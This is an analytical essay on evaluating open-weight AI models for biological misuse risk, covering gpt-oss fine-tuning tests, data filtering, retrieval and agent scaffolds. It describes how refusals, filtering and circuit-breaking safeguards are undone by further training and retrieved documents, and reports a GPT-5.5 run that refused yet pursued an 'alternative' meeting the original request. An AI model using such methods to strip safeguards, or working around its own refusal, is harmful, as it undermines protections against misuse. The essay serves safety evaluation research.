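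Several of METR's recommendations concerned ProtocolQA. At the time, o3 scored above the expert baselines on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA, so whether a model counted as High seemed to depend heavily on that test. METR asked for extra checks on it, and an earlier version was found to have overestimated the models' performance. OpenAI corrected the test and reran all the models. It also trained gpt-oss on tasks closer to ProtocolQA, as METR had recommended, and created TroubleshootingBench as a second test of the same skill.

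One reviewer recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real troubleshooting only imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying that no other test gave the same evidence. A rating that depends on one imperfect test is fragile, but removing ProtocolQA without replacing it might have made models that could not debug protocols look more dangerous than they were.

METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI has not published which expert baselines a model has to exceed, or on how many tests, to count as High. When METR raised this again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. The indicative threshold for TroubleshootingBench is public. But people outside OpenAI cannot tell whether a model that passed this test and failed ProtocolQA would count as High, so they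 cannot work out how large the overall safety margin was.

OpenAI has some reason not to decide by a fixed formula, which could give the wrong answer when a test turns out to be faulty, as ProtocolQA did. OpenAI could still publish the thresholds and explain any departure from them. METR suggests, as a compromise, that developers update their thresholds regularly and share them with the public or outside reviewers before running the tests.

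METR's independence was limited because it worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval before publishing its account. METR says it kept its conclusions but removed one passage at OpenAI's request. The passage compared the published paper with the confidential draft on whether OpenAI had given clear criteria for its thresholds.

### The biology start-up

METR also noted that the assumed threat leaves out the case in which a biology start-up retrains gpt-oss extensively for its own research and then publishes the new weights. METR was not asked whether gpt-oss would be dangerous if someone with more resources than the adversary OpenAI assumed improved it this way, by accident or on purpose.

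The start-up might have laboratory data, trained biologists and legitimate investors, and might never think of itself as an adversary. If the start-up released its improved weights, a malicious user could begin with them and add only a little training. That user's budget might be small, but they would be building on work that would have cost far more than the experiment allowed for. Re-released derivatives (models that other people build from the original weights) are therefore a problem for any test designed around one person doing all the work.

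OpenAI could fairly leave this case out of a single experiment, because no company can imitate every business that might build on its model. But OpenAI advertised gpt-oss as a model to customise, so retraining it and sharing the result is an ordinary use of the release.

### How far the experiment supports a bound

OpenAI's experiment supports the premise that the tester tried additions as strong as the attacker's more than it supports the other premises behind a release-time bound. Few attackers are likely to have a better training system than OpenAI's, and outsiders examined the method. At release, an attacker using much the same approach could probably have beaten OpenAI's score by only a small amount, and might well have done worse.

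But OpenAI concentrated on one approach, further training. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their specialist training set was small and did not cover every relevant skill. They gave the model a browser but did not build more elaborate agent software for biology or combine gpt-oss with other models. Casper and colleagues note that research on modified models has mostly studied further training, although people can also merge models, compress them or alter their internal activity. OpenAI also declined a recommendation to estimate what somebody could do by turning to an open model whenever a closed one refused. It reasoned that the estimate would reveal little because closed models rarely refuse harmless proxy questions. That is true of the proxy tests, but a real attacker would ask harmful questions.

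It is also unclear why the extra biology training produced only a small gain. The model may have been close to its limit, or OpenAI's method may have been unable to get more out of it. Wallace and colleagues have some evidence for the first explanation, which is the more reassuring one. Because OpenAI had reduced the amount of biology in gpt-oss's original training text, they compared it with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained on about twice as much biology. Once both models had stopped refusing, they did about equally well on biology tests. Training on more biology text is therefore probably not a quick way to improve gpt-oss.

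The comparison with o4-mini concerns the overall amount of biology text. OpenAI had also filtered out some especially hazardous documents, and Wallace and colleagues say the missing knowledge might still make a difference. Casper and colleagues describe other studies in which filtering greatly reduced a model's knowledge of dangerous biology, so the effect seems to depend on how a developer filters the data.

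The experiment gives almost no support to the claim that later additions will be small. It used the search tools and training methods of mid-2025, and it ended before other people had the weights. Casper and colleagues cite research outside biology in which training on a few examples, combined with longer reasoning, took a model well beyond its advertised performance. In OpenAI's results, the gap between gpt-oss and the experts was concentrated in protocol debugging, so a later addition might only have to improve the model at that task.

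The study adds a useful new test but still leaves unclear whether the scores track real danger. Most of the tests are harmless proxies, and Wallace and colleagues did not measure how much the fine-tuned model would help a novice in a laboratory. The size of the safety margin is also hard to judge because the High threshold is mostly secret. METR described o3 as close to that threshold, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss was level with o3 on SecureBio's question sets.

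OpenAI describes these results inconsistently. In the biology part of the model card, it says that it designed the conditions to test the model's "upper-bound capabilities". In the cybersecurity part, it warns that the results "likely represent lower bounds on model capability", because better software or elicitation could raise them substantially. The same warning applies to biology. The experiment found a score that a skilled adversary could reach, and gave some reason to think that the same methods would not take that adversary much further in August 2025. This is much more informative than a test of the released model, but the score is not an upper bound on the model's capability.

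### The comparison with rival open models

In the 2026 conference version of the paper, Wallace and colleagues draw a narrower conclusion, that the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited. The experiment supports this claim about marginal risk better than it supports an upper bound on later misuse.

OpenAI did not give the rival open models any further training. It also tested DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 without a browser on the long-form questions, while the OpenAI models had one. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore underestimated what the rivals could do in the worst case. This makes the difference between the rivals and gpt-oss look too large, so OpenAI will tend to err on the side of caution by overstating the marginal risk of its release.

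The comparison could still understate the risk. Wallace and colleagues note that models with similar scores can differ in how easy they are to run or to train further. Gpt-oss-120b fits on a single graphics processor, which could make it more convenient for an attacker than a larger rival. If it also responds better to further training, a comparison with rivals that weren't trained further won't show that.

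The marginal-risk conclusion also depended on timing. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, the strongest open model available when SecureBio did its assessment, and SecureBio found the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally ahead. OpenAI then tested the newly released Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 and found them competitive with it. If OpenAI had published the weights before those two models came out, the same scores would have looked more like an advance over existing open models. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 counted in OpenAI's favour even though the comparison didn't require evidence that they were safe.

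Wallace and colleagues, like Tse and colleagues, warn that small increases in risk can add up over a series of releases, and they say that developers should also consider absolute risk. Judging absolute risk requires an estimate of each model's worst case, and OpenAI had no such estimate for the rival models in this comparison.

### How common such tests are

Other developers could have supplied those estimates, but few test their models this way. Casper and colleagues knew of no other pre-release test like OpenAI's. Writing for the research institute RAND in May 2026, Paskov and colleagues argue that existing evaluation practices suit closed models and miss risks specific to open ones. They reviewed 37 model families and found that the evaluations of most followed none of the approaches they propose.

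Cost may explain some of this. OpenAI already had the training system, a set of private biology tests and a relationship with SecureBio, and a smaller developer would have to buy or build much of that. Developers also have no standard procedure to follow. Casper and colleagues say that results can change with the training settings a tester chooses, so two developers could run "worst-case" tests that have little in common.

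A developer who cannot afford to imitate a well-funded adversary could at least check what its model will do once it stops refusing harmful requests. FAR.AI's *The Safety Gap Toolkit* provides software for comparing models with and without their safeguards, and reports that the difference in dangerous capability grows as models get larger. Casper and colleagues warn that without common tests of this kind, developers have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that make a released model look safe.

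The gpt-oss results are also becoming outdated. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of only four months in the first part of 2026. An attacker can now choose open models much more capable than o3, and the gpt-oss results do not apply to them. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued at a similar pace. A developer whose model reached High in a worst-case test could no longer justify publishing the weights by the model's low capability.

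## Retrieval: knowledge supplied from outside the weights

Retrieval means giving a model outside documents or web pages to read while it answers, as OpenAI did when it gave its modified gpt-oss a browser. The documents don't change the weights, and a user can replace them with newer or better ones at any time. A developer who finds that a model knows little about dangerous biology has checked only the knowledge in its weights, and retrieved documents could still supply what is missing.

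### How retrieval works

A model can use the knowledge stored in its weights and the text available to it while it answers, called its context. The context includes the user's question and any documents supplied with it. The model can no longer use this text once it is removed from the context.

A simple retrieval system works in four steps:

1. Software splits a collection of documents into passages and builds an index of them. Web search engines have already done something similar for much of the internet.
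2. The software turns the user's question into a search query, or the model writes one itself.
3. The search tool ranks the passages, either by the words they share with the query or by comparing numerical representations of their meaning, and returns the best few.
4. The software adds those passages to the context, and the model writes its answer.

A search agent repeats the last three steps many times, using what it has read to decide what to look for next.

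### Closed-book and open-book scores

On a closed-book test, the model answers from its weights alone. On an open-book test, it also has documents or a search tool. Suppose a model already knows the answers to a share k of the questions. For the others, the search tool finds a passage containing the answer a share f of the time, and the model uses that passage correctly a share u of the time. If searching never spoils an answer the model already knew, its open-book score is

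k + (1 − k) × f × u.

If f × u is 0.8, a model that scores 20% closed-book will score 84% open-book, and one that scores 60% will score 92%, so the gap between them shrinks from 40 percentage points to 8.

Real search agents show a similar pattern. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports scores on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-research questions. A question counts as solved if any of four attempts succeeds. MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of the questions without tools and about 73% with search, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro went from 20.4% to about 70%.

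The ranking of two models can reverse when both are given documents to consult. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, replaced the names of people, places and organisations in the training text with placeholders, so that their models learned almost no facts about them. One such model scored 2.1% on a closed-book test of general facts, and an otherwise identical model trained on ordinary text scored 27.3%. But when both had passages from Wikipedia, the model trained with placeholders scored 44.9% on a set of real search-engine questions and the other scored 35.7%.

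### The "Deep Ignorance" experiment

A developer can try to keep hazardous knowledge out of the weights by filtering the pretraining data, the text a model first learns from. This could make a bound set at release last longer, because people who train the model further would have to teach it the subject instead of undoing its refusals. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues at the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford ran the main experiment on this idea in *Deep Ignorance* (2025).

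The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. One learned from unfiltered text. For the others, they flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of about 6,200, mostly from virology and related fields. The strong filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining set. The weak filter did the same for most of the training, but in the final stage it kept flagged documents that a second model classified as harmless. Filtering added less than 1% to the total computation.

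The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with the biology questions in WMDP. The public version of that test is easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. They therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone. They also ran a version that scored each answer separately, so that the model couldn't compare the options.

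| Model | WMDP biology, multiple choice | WMDP biology, options scored separately | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% |

On the harder version, both filtered models scored at about chance. On multiple choice they still scored 9 or 10 points above chance, so they may have kept some relevant knowledge or found other shortcuts. The low scores don't seem to come from unfamiliarity with the format, since extra practice on multiple-choice questions raised the scores of the unfiltered and weak-filter models by about two points each.

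O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models further on scientific papers about the missing subject. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps and about 305 million tokens (word fragments), the longest run in the study. Safeguards added after pretraining lasted less than a tenth as long. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text also quickly undid those safeguards, but it did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the missing subject.

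This is a big improvement on earlier methods, but still a small obstacle in absolute terms. The training took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can manage a short training run can manage a longer one at little extra cost. They think collecting good training text may be harder, and note that the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make.

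For the open-book test, a language model wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well when the relevant abstract was in the context. In the formula, filtering had lowered k, but supplying the abstract set f to 1, and u was high even for a model that knew little biology.

The design made this result likely, because the researchers had asked for questions that a non-expert would find trivial given the abstract. The result shows that a model can find an answer in a short passage on a subject it was not trained on. The experiment did not test whether a model can work through a whole textbook and apply it to a new problem, which is much harder.

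O'Brien and colleagues also tried circuit-breaking, a later round of training that disrupts how a model processes hazardous topics. Filtered models with this defence mostly failed to answer even when the abstract was in the prompt, and they also resisted further training alone. But none of the models resisted further training combined with the abstract in the prompt, so a developer who tested each separately would have overestimated the protection.

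### Later work on filtering

O'Brien and colleagues warned that a different attack might recover the knowledge more effectively than theirs, and later researchers have found some evidence of this. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) retested the released models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* and found that the filtered model's advantage could disappear or reverse under different conditions. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) compared several safeguards, including a Deep Ignorance model, and reported that none prevented relearning, although some slowed it.

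Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, did a similar experiment with medicine as a harmless stand-in. After filtering alone, their largest model, with about a billion parameters, needed only 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of a novel, to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model. When they also periodically trained the model against medical text during pretraining, it needed 2.1 million tokens, about 20 times as many.

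Both figures are far smaller than the 305 million tokens in the earlier study, but the two studies measured different things. A model can probably get better at predicting medical text just by learning its vocabulary and style, whereas WMDP tests knowledge of particular facts. Still, the comparison shows that no single figure describes how long filtering lasts.

Other researchers are trying to make the removal more precise. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents, because unwanted material often appears in otherwise harmless text. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, this required roughly twice as much further training as document filtering. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), researchers trained a small model on Wikipedia and confined its biology knowledge to a part they could then remove. The removal held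 up under further training.

All these language models are far smaller than the open-weight models people worry about, and it is hard to tell what large developers do. O'Brien and colleagues found that several mentioned filtering harmful text, but none said precisely what they removed or how well it worked. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for personal data and sexual content but leaves filters for individual harms to future work.

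### Can a model search well in a field it doesn't know?

The formula assumes that f and u do not depend on k. That may be wrong, because a person who knows a field also knows which terms to search for, which papers to trust and when a result looks odd. Casper and colleagues note that human experts are better than non-experts at finding answers in the expert's field, and think the same could be true of language models. When they wrote, they knew of no direct test of this in large models.

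The closest test since then is *LiveBrowseComp*. Its 335 questions depend on obscure facts published in the previous 90 days, so models cannot have learned the answers in training. All 11 models scored below 2% without search. The table compares some of the models' scores with search to human scores. The people had only a web search engine and had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up.

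| | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62.4% | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% |
| People using web search | 30% | 31% |

People found the two sets equally hard, but every model scored 14 to 36 points lower on the recent facts. Some of that drop must come from losing answers the models could have given from memory. On BrowseComp, the models that took the closed-book test solved between 20% and 45% of the questions without searching, so losing those answers could account for much of the difference. The drop therefore may not mean that models search badly when they don't already know the subject.

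Records of the agents' actions are better evidence that a model's knowledge helps it search. On a related set of questions, more than half of the agents' queries started from something the model had come up with itself rather than something it had read. When the researchers removed all the documents that supported the right answers, fruitless searching led the models away from answers they knew, and their average score fell to 6.2%, well below the 26.1% the same models scored without search.

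Cohen and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. They gave both models the same Wikipedia search tool and let each decide when to use it. On the search-engine questions, the model with fewer facts stored in its weights searched more often (56% versus 41% of the time) and answered more of them correctly (44.9% versus 38.2%). It also gave fewer answers unsupported by the retrieved text. Having fewer stored facts seems to have made it more likely to search and to rely on what it found.

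Neither study settles the case that matters for biology, where a model lacks a field's concepts as well as its facts. The agents in the first study lacked recent facts but understood the fields those facts came from. The models in the second lacked facts about named people and places but could learn general concepts from the rest of the text. A model that had never learned virology might not recognise the right paper when it found it.

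A direct test would give filtered and unfiltered versions of one large model the same search tool and long research tasks in the filtered field. No one seems to have published such a test. The models O'Brien and colleagues released are an obvious starting point, but they are small and have not been trained to work as search agents. Until someone runs this test, developers can't assume that a filtered model's ignorance will stop it from finding what it needs, though search may not make up for all of the missing knowledge.

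### Does it matter if the text is already public?

O'Brien and colleagues raise the objection that a model that finds hazardous information with a search tool offers little uplift, because a person could use the same tool without the model. A search tool also can't supply much of the tacit knowledge that laboratory work requires, because papers leave it out.

The argument about public text is strongest for a single fact that is easy to find. It is weaker when the task is to choose among hundreds of papers, notice that two conflict, combine the useful parts and explain them to someone without the background to read them. A novice with a search engine has access to the same text but may not be able to do any of this.

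*LiveBrowseComp* gives some support to this reply. All its answers were on the public web and the models knew almost none of them beforehand, yet GPT-5.4 found 43% of them, while people using the same search engine found 31%. But that lead is fairly small, and the questions were about things like films, sports and software flaws, where finding the answer is the whole task. In biology, the person would still have to understand the answer and act on it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tests part of this with computer-based tasks that novices could spend up to 13 hours on, but measuring practical skill requires laboratory trials.

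The objection therefore justifies a lower estimate of the marginal risk from retrieval, but it doesn't make closed-book tests a good guide to that risk. If a model helps a novice mainly by selecting and explaining sources, the developer should measure how well it does that, which requires testing it with sources.

### What an open-book test could establish

In the most informative open-book test before release, specialists would choose the best available documents and put them in the model's context. This would set f to 1, as O'Brien and colleagues did with their abstracts, but the tasks would be harder. If the model still scored well below the danger threshold, better search over the same documents would be unlikely to raise its score to the threshold, as long as nothing else changed, because the model would already have had the right documents.

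That is closer to an upper bound than most release-time tests provide, but it covers only one kind of improvement. Further training could make the model better at using what it reads, as it did in the combined attack on the filtered models. New documents could also help, since a model that can't follow a specialist paper might follow a clear tutorial published a year later. At the extreme, a document might explain everything so clearly that the reader no longer needs the model, and the danger would then come from the document.

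Specialists also can't always tell which documents are best, particularly for a long task in which each result determines what to look up next. For tasks like these, the developer has to give the model a live search tool and see how far it gets. The score is then a lower bound that depends on the search tools available at the time, and agents have a lot of room to improve. In the *LiveBrowseComp* experiments, agents that had retrieved a document supporting the right answer used it less than a third of the time. An agent that made better use of what it retrieved could score much higher with the same search engine and the same public documents.

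## Tools and agent scaffolds

In the *LiveBrowseComp* experiments, many search agents found a document containing the right answer but overlooked it. Better software around the model may be enough to fix this. For example, a programmer could have the model take notes on what it reads, or check its answer against the documents before submitting it.

A model uses tools when it calls other software, such as a search engine, a calculator or a program that runs code, and reads the result. An agent scaffold, sometimes called a harness, is software that lets a model plan, call tools and work through many steps. Programmers often publish their scaffolds, and many scaffolds work with more than one model, so someone with a copy of the weights has a growing number to choose from.

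### How a scaffold works

A language model writes some text and stops. A scaffold turns it into an agent by running it in a loop:

1. The scaffold gives the model a goal, a list of tools and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The model writes a plan, or a request to use one of the tools.
3. The scaffold carries out the request, for example by running some code, and adds the result to the record.
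4. The model reads the result and decides whether to continue, correct a mistake or submit an answer.

Some more elaborate scaffolds divide the work among several copies of the model. Others have the model propose several next steps and use a second model to choose one.

Error checking can account for much of a scaffold's benefit. Suppose a task has 20 steps, the model gets each one right 90% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the result. The model will complete the task in about 12% of attempts (0.9²⁰). If the scaffold detects every mistake and lets the model retry that step once, the success rate for each step rises to 99% and the completion rate to 82%, with the same weights and the same first-attempt accuracy. If the scaffold detects only half the mistakes, the completion rate is 32%.

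This assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, which is often untrue. A model that always makes the same mistake, as the modified gpt-oss often seemed to on troubleshooting questions, won't do better on another try. The scaffold also needs some way to detect the mistake. It can run code to check whether it crashes, but it can't check whether a laboratory experiment would have worked.

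### Compute-equivalent gain

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known attempt to measure such gains. It surveys techniques that improve a model after its initial training and sorts them into five types. The table gives one example of each. Costs are relative to the original model, and a running cost of 1 means no increase.

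| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time training cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Teaching a model to use a calculator, search engine and other software | Over 20 on some tests | 0.1% | 1 |
| Prompting | Asking for step-by-step reasoning | About 9 on some maths tests | None | 10 |
| Scaffolding | An agent that explores several lines of action and learns from failed attempts | Over 10 on a programming test | None | 80 |
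| Solution choice | Writing 100 answers and having a trained checker pick one | Over 26 on a maths test | 0.05% | 200 |
| Data | Further training on programming puzzles that the model wrote and solved itself | Over 22 on a programming test | 0.04% | 1 |

Five-point gains on a maths test and a programming test may not be equally impressive, so Davidson and colleagues convert both into a common unit. They take a model trained with computing power C, apply a technique and measure the new score. They then estimate C′, the computing power needed to train a model that reaches the same score without the technique. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means the technique helped as much on that test as training with five times the computing power.

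Most of the techniques had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. In a summary with the same title, Epoch AI described this as the equivalent of 5 to 20 times more training compute for less than 1% of the cost. These are typical values, and the body of the summary gives a wider range of 5 to 30 and a one-time cost that was always below 10%.

Because the cost is low, more people could make the improvement. Davidson and colleagues put the computing cost of training GPT-4 at about $50 million. One per cent of that is $500,000, well within the budget of the adversary OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss. The estimate leaves out labour, which can be expensive. One technique needed people to label 800,000 steps of mathematical reasoning. Running costs can also rise steeply, but someone who needs only one answer can afford to pay 80 or 200 times the usual price.

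### A worked example

The tool-using model in the table is Toolformer, which has about 6 billion parameters. By Davidson and colleagues' estimate, its original training took 1.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations, and teaching it to use tools took another 10¹⁹, or less than 0.1% of that. With its tools, it outperformed GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions involving dates. GPT-3's training took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations. The compute-equivalent gain on those tests is therefore at least

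3.1 × 10²³ ÷ 1.5 × 10²² ≈ 21.

That doesn't make Toolformer as good as GPT-3 in general. On another set of questions, the comparison supports a gain of only about 7. Toolformer showed no significant improvement on translation, even though one of its tools was a translation system. The two models also had different developers and training data, so some of the difference may not be due to tools.

Gains on different tasks can't be multiplied, because each gain applies only to the test it was measured on. If a calculator improves performance on arithmetic by a factor of 20 and a search engine does the same for factual questions, having both doesn't improve either by a factor of 400, because each tool helps little with the other task.

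Multiplying the compute-equivalent gains of two additions can give the wrong combined gain, even on a single test. Suppose the score rises by 10 points each time a developer uses ten times as much computing power for training. An addition worth d points then has a compute-equivalent gain of 10^(d/10). A scaffold that adds 10 points has a gain of 10, and a search tool that adds 7 points has a gain of about 5. Their combined gain is about 50 only if together they add the full 17 points. If they help with some of the same questions and add only 12 points together, the combined gain is about 16.

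Davidson and colleagues suspected that in most combinations each new technique adds less than it would alone, but they had too little data to check. One of their examples is AlphaCode, a programming system whose developers added six techniques one after another. The share of problems that a one-billion-parameter version could solve rose from 6.7% to 12.2%. Two of the techniques accounted for nearly all of the increase, and three slightly lowered the score.

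The same formula shows why some published gains are enormous. If extra training barely improves the score on a test, a modest improvement from another technique will be equivalent to a very large increase in computing power. For one combination of techniques on a hard maths test, Davidson and colleagues calculated a gain of 1.2 million, which they didn't believe. Many agents have no meaningful figure, because a model without tools can't browse the web or play a computer game however much training it has had, so there is no C′ to estimate. A developer therefore can't predict what an agent will do by multiplying the model's tool-free score by a standard factor.

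### How far the 2023 estimates carry over

Davidson and colleagues relied on existing papers instead of running their own experiments, and those papers' authors had reason to choose tests that favored their techniques. Some of the large models used for comparison were also undertrained for their size, which made the techniques look more valuable. When Davidson and colleagues used newer models to recalculate the gain from step-by-step reasoning, their estimates were smaller.

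A bigger problem with applying the estimates today is that developers have since built many of these techniques into their models. Someone who downloads gpt-oss, which already reasons step by step and uses tools, can't get the full 2023 gain by adding those techniques again. The estimates show that an inexpensive change can have a large effect, but not how much a model that already has the obvious improvements can still gain.

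The most useful result for a release-time bound would be a limit on the total improvement from any number of techniques combined. Davidson and colleagues listed this as a question for future research. They also thought a developer could leave a smaller safety margin if it monitored how customers used the model and stopped risky enhancements, but a developer can't do either once it has published the weights.

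### METR's experiment

In 2024 METR tried to measure how much a model can still improve after its developer has trained it well. It used 195 fairly easy agent tasks, including programming, repairing servers and answering questions that required research. The tasks didn't test dangerous abilities, but METR hoped that gains on them would resemble gains on tests that do.

METR first tested three successive versions of GPT-4 in the same simple scaffold, which could only run commands and code. The earliest was the raw model, before OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions. METR then kept the latest version and improved the scaffold in stages, adding tools for browsing, editing files and organising the model's reasoning. In the final scaffold, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose one.

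| System | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Raw GPT-4, simple scaffold | 5% ± 2 |
| June 2023 GPT-4, simple scaffold | 30% ± 6 |
| June 2023 GPT-4, METR's best scaffold | 38% ± 6 |

OpenAI's training added 26 percentage points before rounding, about as much as METR's best agent gained from using GPT-4 instead of GPT-3.5 Turbo. METR's own work added 8 points, a gain that was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has competently trained it to act as an agent.

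This is the best evidence in this area for a release-time bound. METR's skilled staff put real effort into the scaffold and got only a modest improvement. Longer runs probably wouldn't have changed that, since scores had levelled off before the agents reached their limit of 500,000 tokens per task.

But the result is compatible with a fairly large gain. If the errors in the last two scores were independent, a 95% interval for the difference would run from slightly below zero to about 16 points, and a gain of 16 points would be an increase of more than half. METR also had less freedom than someone with open weights, because it could train GPT-4 only through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which offered one kind of training. METR thought that full access might have produced much stronger results. It hadn't tried some obvious methods, such as training the model on recordings of people doing similar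 tasks. Dangerous tasks might have more room for improvement, because they are probably less like the work OpenAI had trained the model to do. On the other hand, the estimates may be too high, because METR chose tasks on which these agents would get some answers right and some wrong, which tends to exaggerate differences between them.

METR wrote, "We expect substantial headroom to remain," which seems fair. The experiment suggests that developers who test a raw model will badly underestimate its abilities, and that testing a well-trained model in a decent scaffold will reduce the error. It doesn't show that the remaining gap is small for every kind of task.

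Choosing a decent scaffold is also harder than it sounds. METR tried two popular open-source agents with the same GPT-4 model, and both did noticeably worse than its own simplest scaffold, a short program. A developer who used either agent for a release-time test would have published a lower score than the model could reach with that program.

### One model in different scaffolds

Much larger differences appeared in 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. The score depends on whether the player finishes and how many actions it needs compared with a human. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, keeps its standard scaffold minimal to compare companies' models on equal terms.

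GPT-5.6 Sol had solved open problems in mathematics but did badly on the ARC-AGI-3 games, which puzzled OpenAI. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes much of the poor performance to memory. The standard scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again from a list of moves and some brief notes. The scaffold also deleted the oldest part of the record when it grew too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the history summarised instead of cut. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

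ARC Prize then began publishing results for scaffolds adapted to particular companies' models alongside its standard results. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with the adapted one. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes ARC Prize results in which the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% and 100% respectively. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports a similar gap for one of Google's models.

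| Model | Standard scaffold | Adapted scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

At the highest reasoning setting, a full run of GPT-6 Astra cost about $26,000 in the standard scaffold and $17,000 in the adapted one. With reasoning turned off, the model still scored 96.7% in the adapted scaffold, 34 points more than its best result in the standard one. A tester who kept the standard scaffold and only raised the reasoning setting would therefore have greatly underestimated the model's ability.

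The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is right about the size of the effect, but its headline goes too far, because the high score needed both the stronger model and the better scaffold. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two kinds of memory support and scored only 38.3%, although on a different set of games.

A developer could object that these gaps come from poor testing and would disappear if the tester knew the model well. This is partly right, since OpenAI already used both memory settings in its own products and a careful test by OpenAI would have included them. Most of the gap was therefore an elicitation shortfall on the day of the test, and only a small part was later growth. But this could not be seen from the low score. GPT-5.6 Sol took a long time over each move and made little progress, as it also would have if the games were simply too hard for it. OpenAI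 found the cause by reading the records of play, and says it had been misled in this way before.

Outsiders can find such improvements as well. Strands Agents, an open-source agent software project, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 with its scaffold, compared with an official score of 30.16%. The size of the gain is uncertain because the project was reporting on its own product and may have used different games from the official test. The project had no access to Claude's weights, but someone working with an open-weight model could also keep and edit all of the model's reasoning, which OpenAI hides from users of its own models.

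It is also hard for a developer to try as many ideas before a release as outsiders can try afterward. Faisal reports that 8,466 teams submitted 98,208 entries to the 2026 ARC Prize competitions, and the winning solutions are open source. Biological misuse doesn't attract prize competitions, but a scaffold that helps a model keep track of a long game might also help it keep track of a long research project.

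Models are starting to build part of the scaffold themselves. In a third set-up, ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra a place to write and run code. The model wrote programs to read the game board, search for routes and test its predictions. In longer games, it combined these programs into small software libraries. An attacker with a model like this would need less programming skill than METR's staff had in 2024.

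It is still uncertain how much of this applies to biology. ARC-AGI-3 requires remembering information over hundreds of moves, which the standard scaffold handled poorly. A single written question about virology fits in the model's context, so better memory software probably wouldn't raise the score much. It is more likely to help with long tasks, in which a model has to read papers, run programs and use earlier results to decide what to do next.

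### Agent tests in biology

SecureBio has published several tests of this longer kind. In April 2026 it tested an early version of GPT-5.5 on ABC-Bench, a set of three tasks that combine molecular biology with programming. The model matched or outperformed GPT-5.4 on all three and beat the median human expert, though other models held the top scores.

Every model in that comparison used the same general-purpose scaffold, with tools for running code and some specialised programs. That is a sensible way to rank models, but it doesn't show how well any of them would do in a scaffold designed for the task. SecureBio's reviewers thought GPT-5.5 reasoned well about biology but sometimes made simple mistakes with its tools, such as submitting a script with the wrong indentation. A scaffold that ran each script before accepting it could catch that mistake, so a little more software would probably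 have recovered some of the missing points.

Another SecureBio test, ABLE, gives language models access to specialised biology software, such as AlphaFold 3. Its nine tasks come from a protein-design project. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 understood the available programs well and was good at combining them with web search and code. When refusals were excluded, GPT-5.5 performed about as well as the other leading models.

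That last result is based on few answers, because GPT-5.5 usually refused on most of the tasks. The refusals were also unreliable. In one task the model gave a refusal in every run but still earned some credit, because it went on to research an "alternative" that met many of the original requirements. SecureBio had human baselines for only three of the nine tasks.

ABLE also does not establish whether a language model with AlphaFold is much more powerful than either alone. All the models had the biology software, so the scores measure how well they used it rather than how much it added. To measure how much it added, the same tasks would have to be run twice more, once with the models but without the software, and once with a person using the software without a language model.

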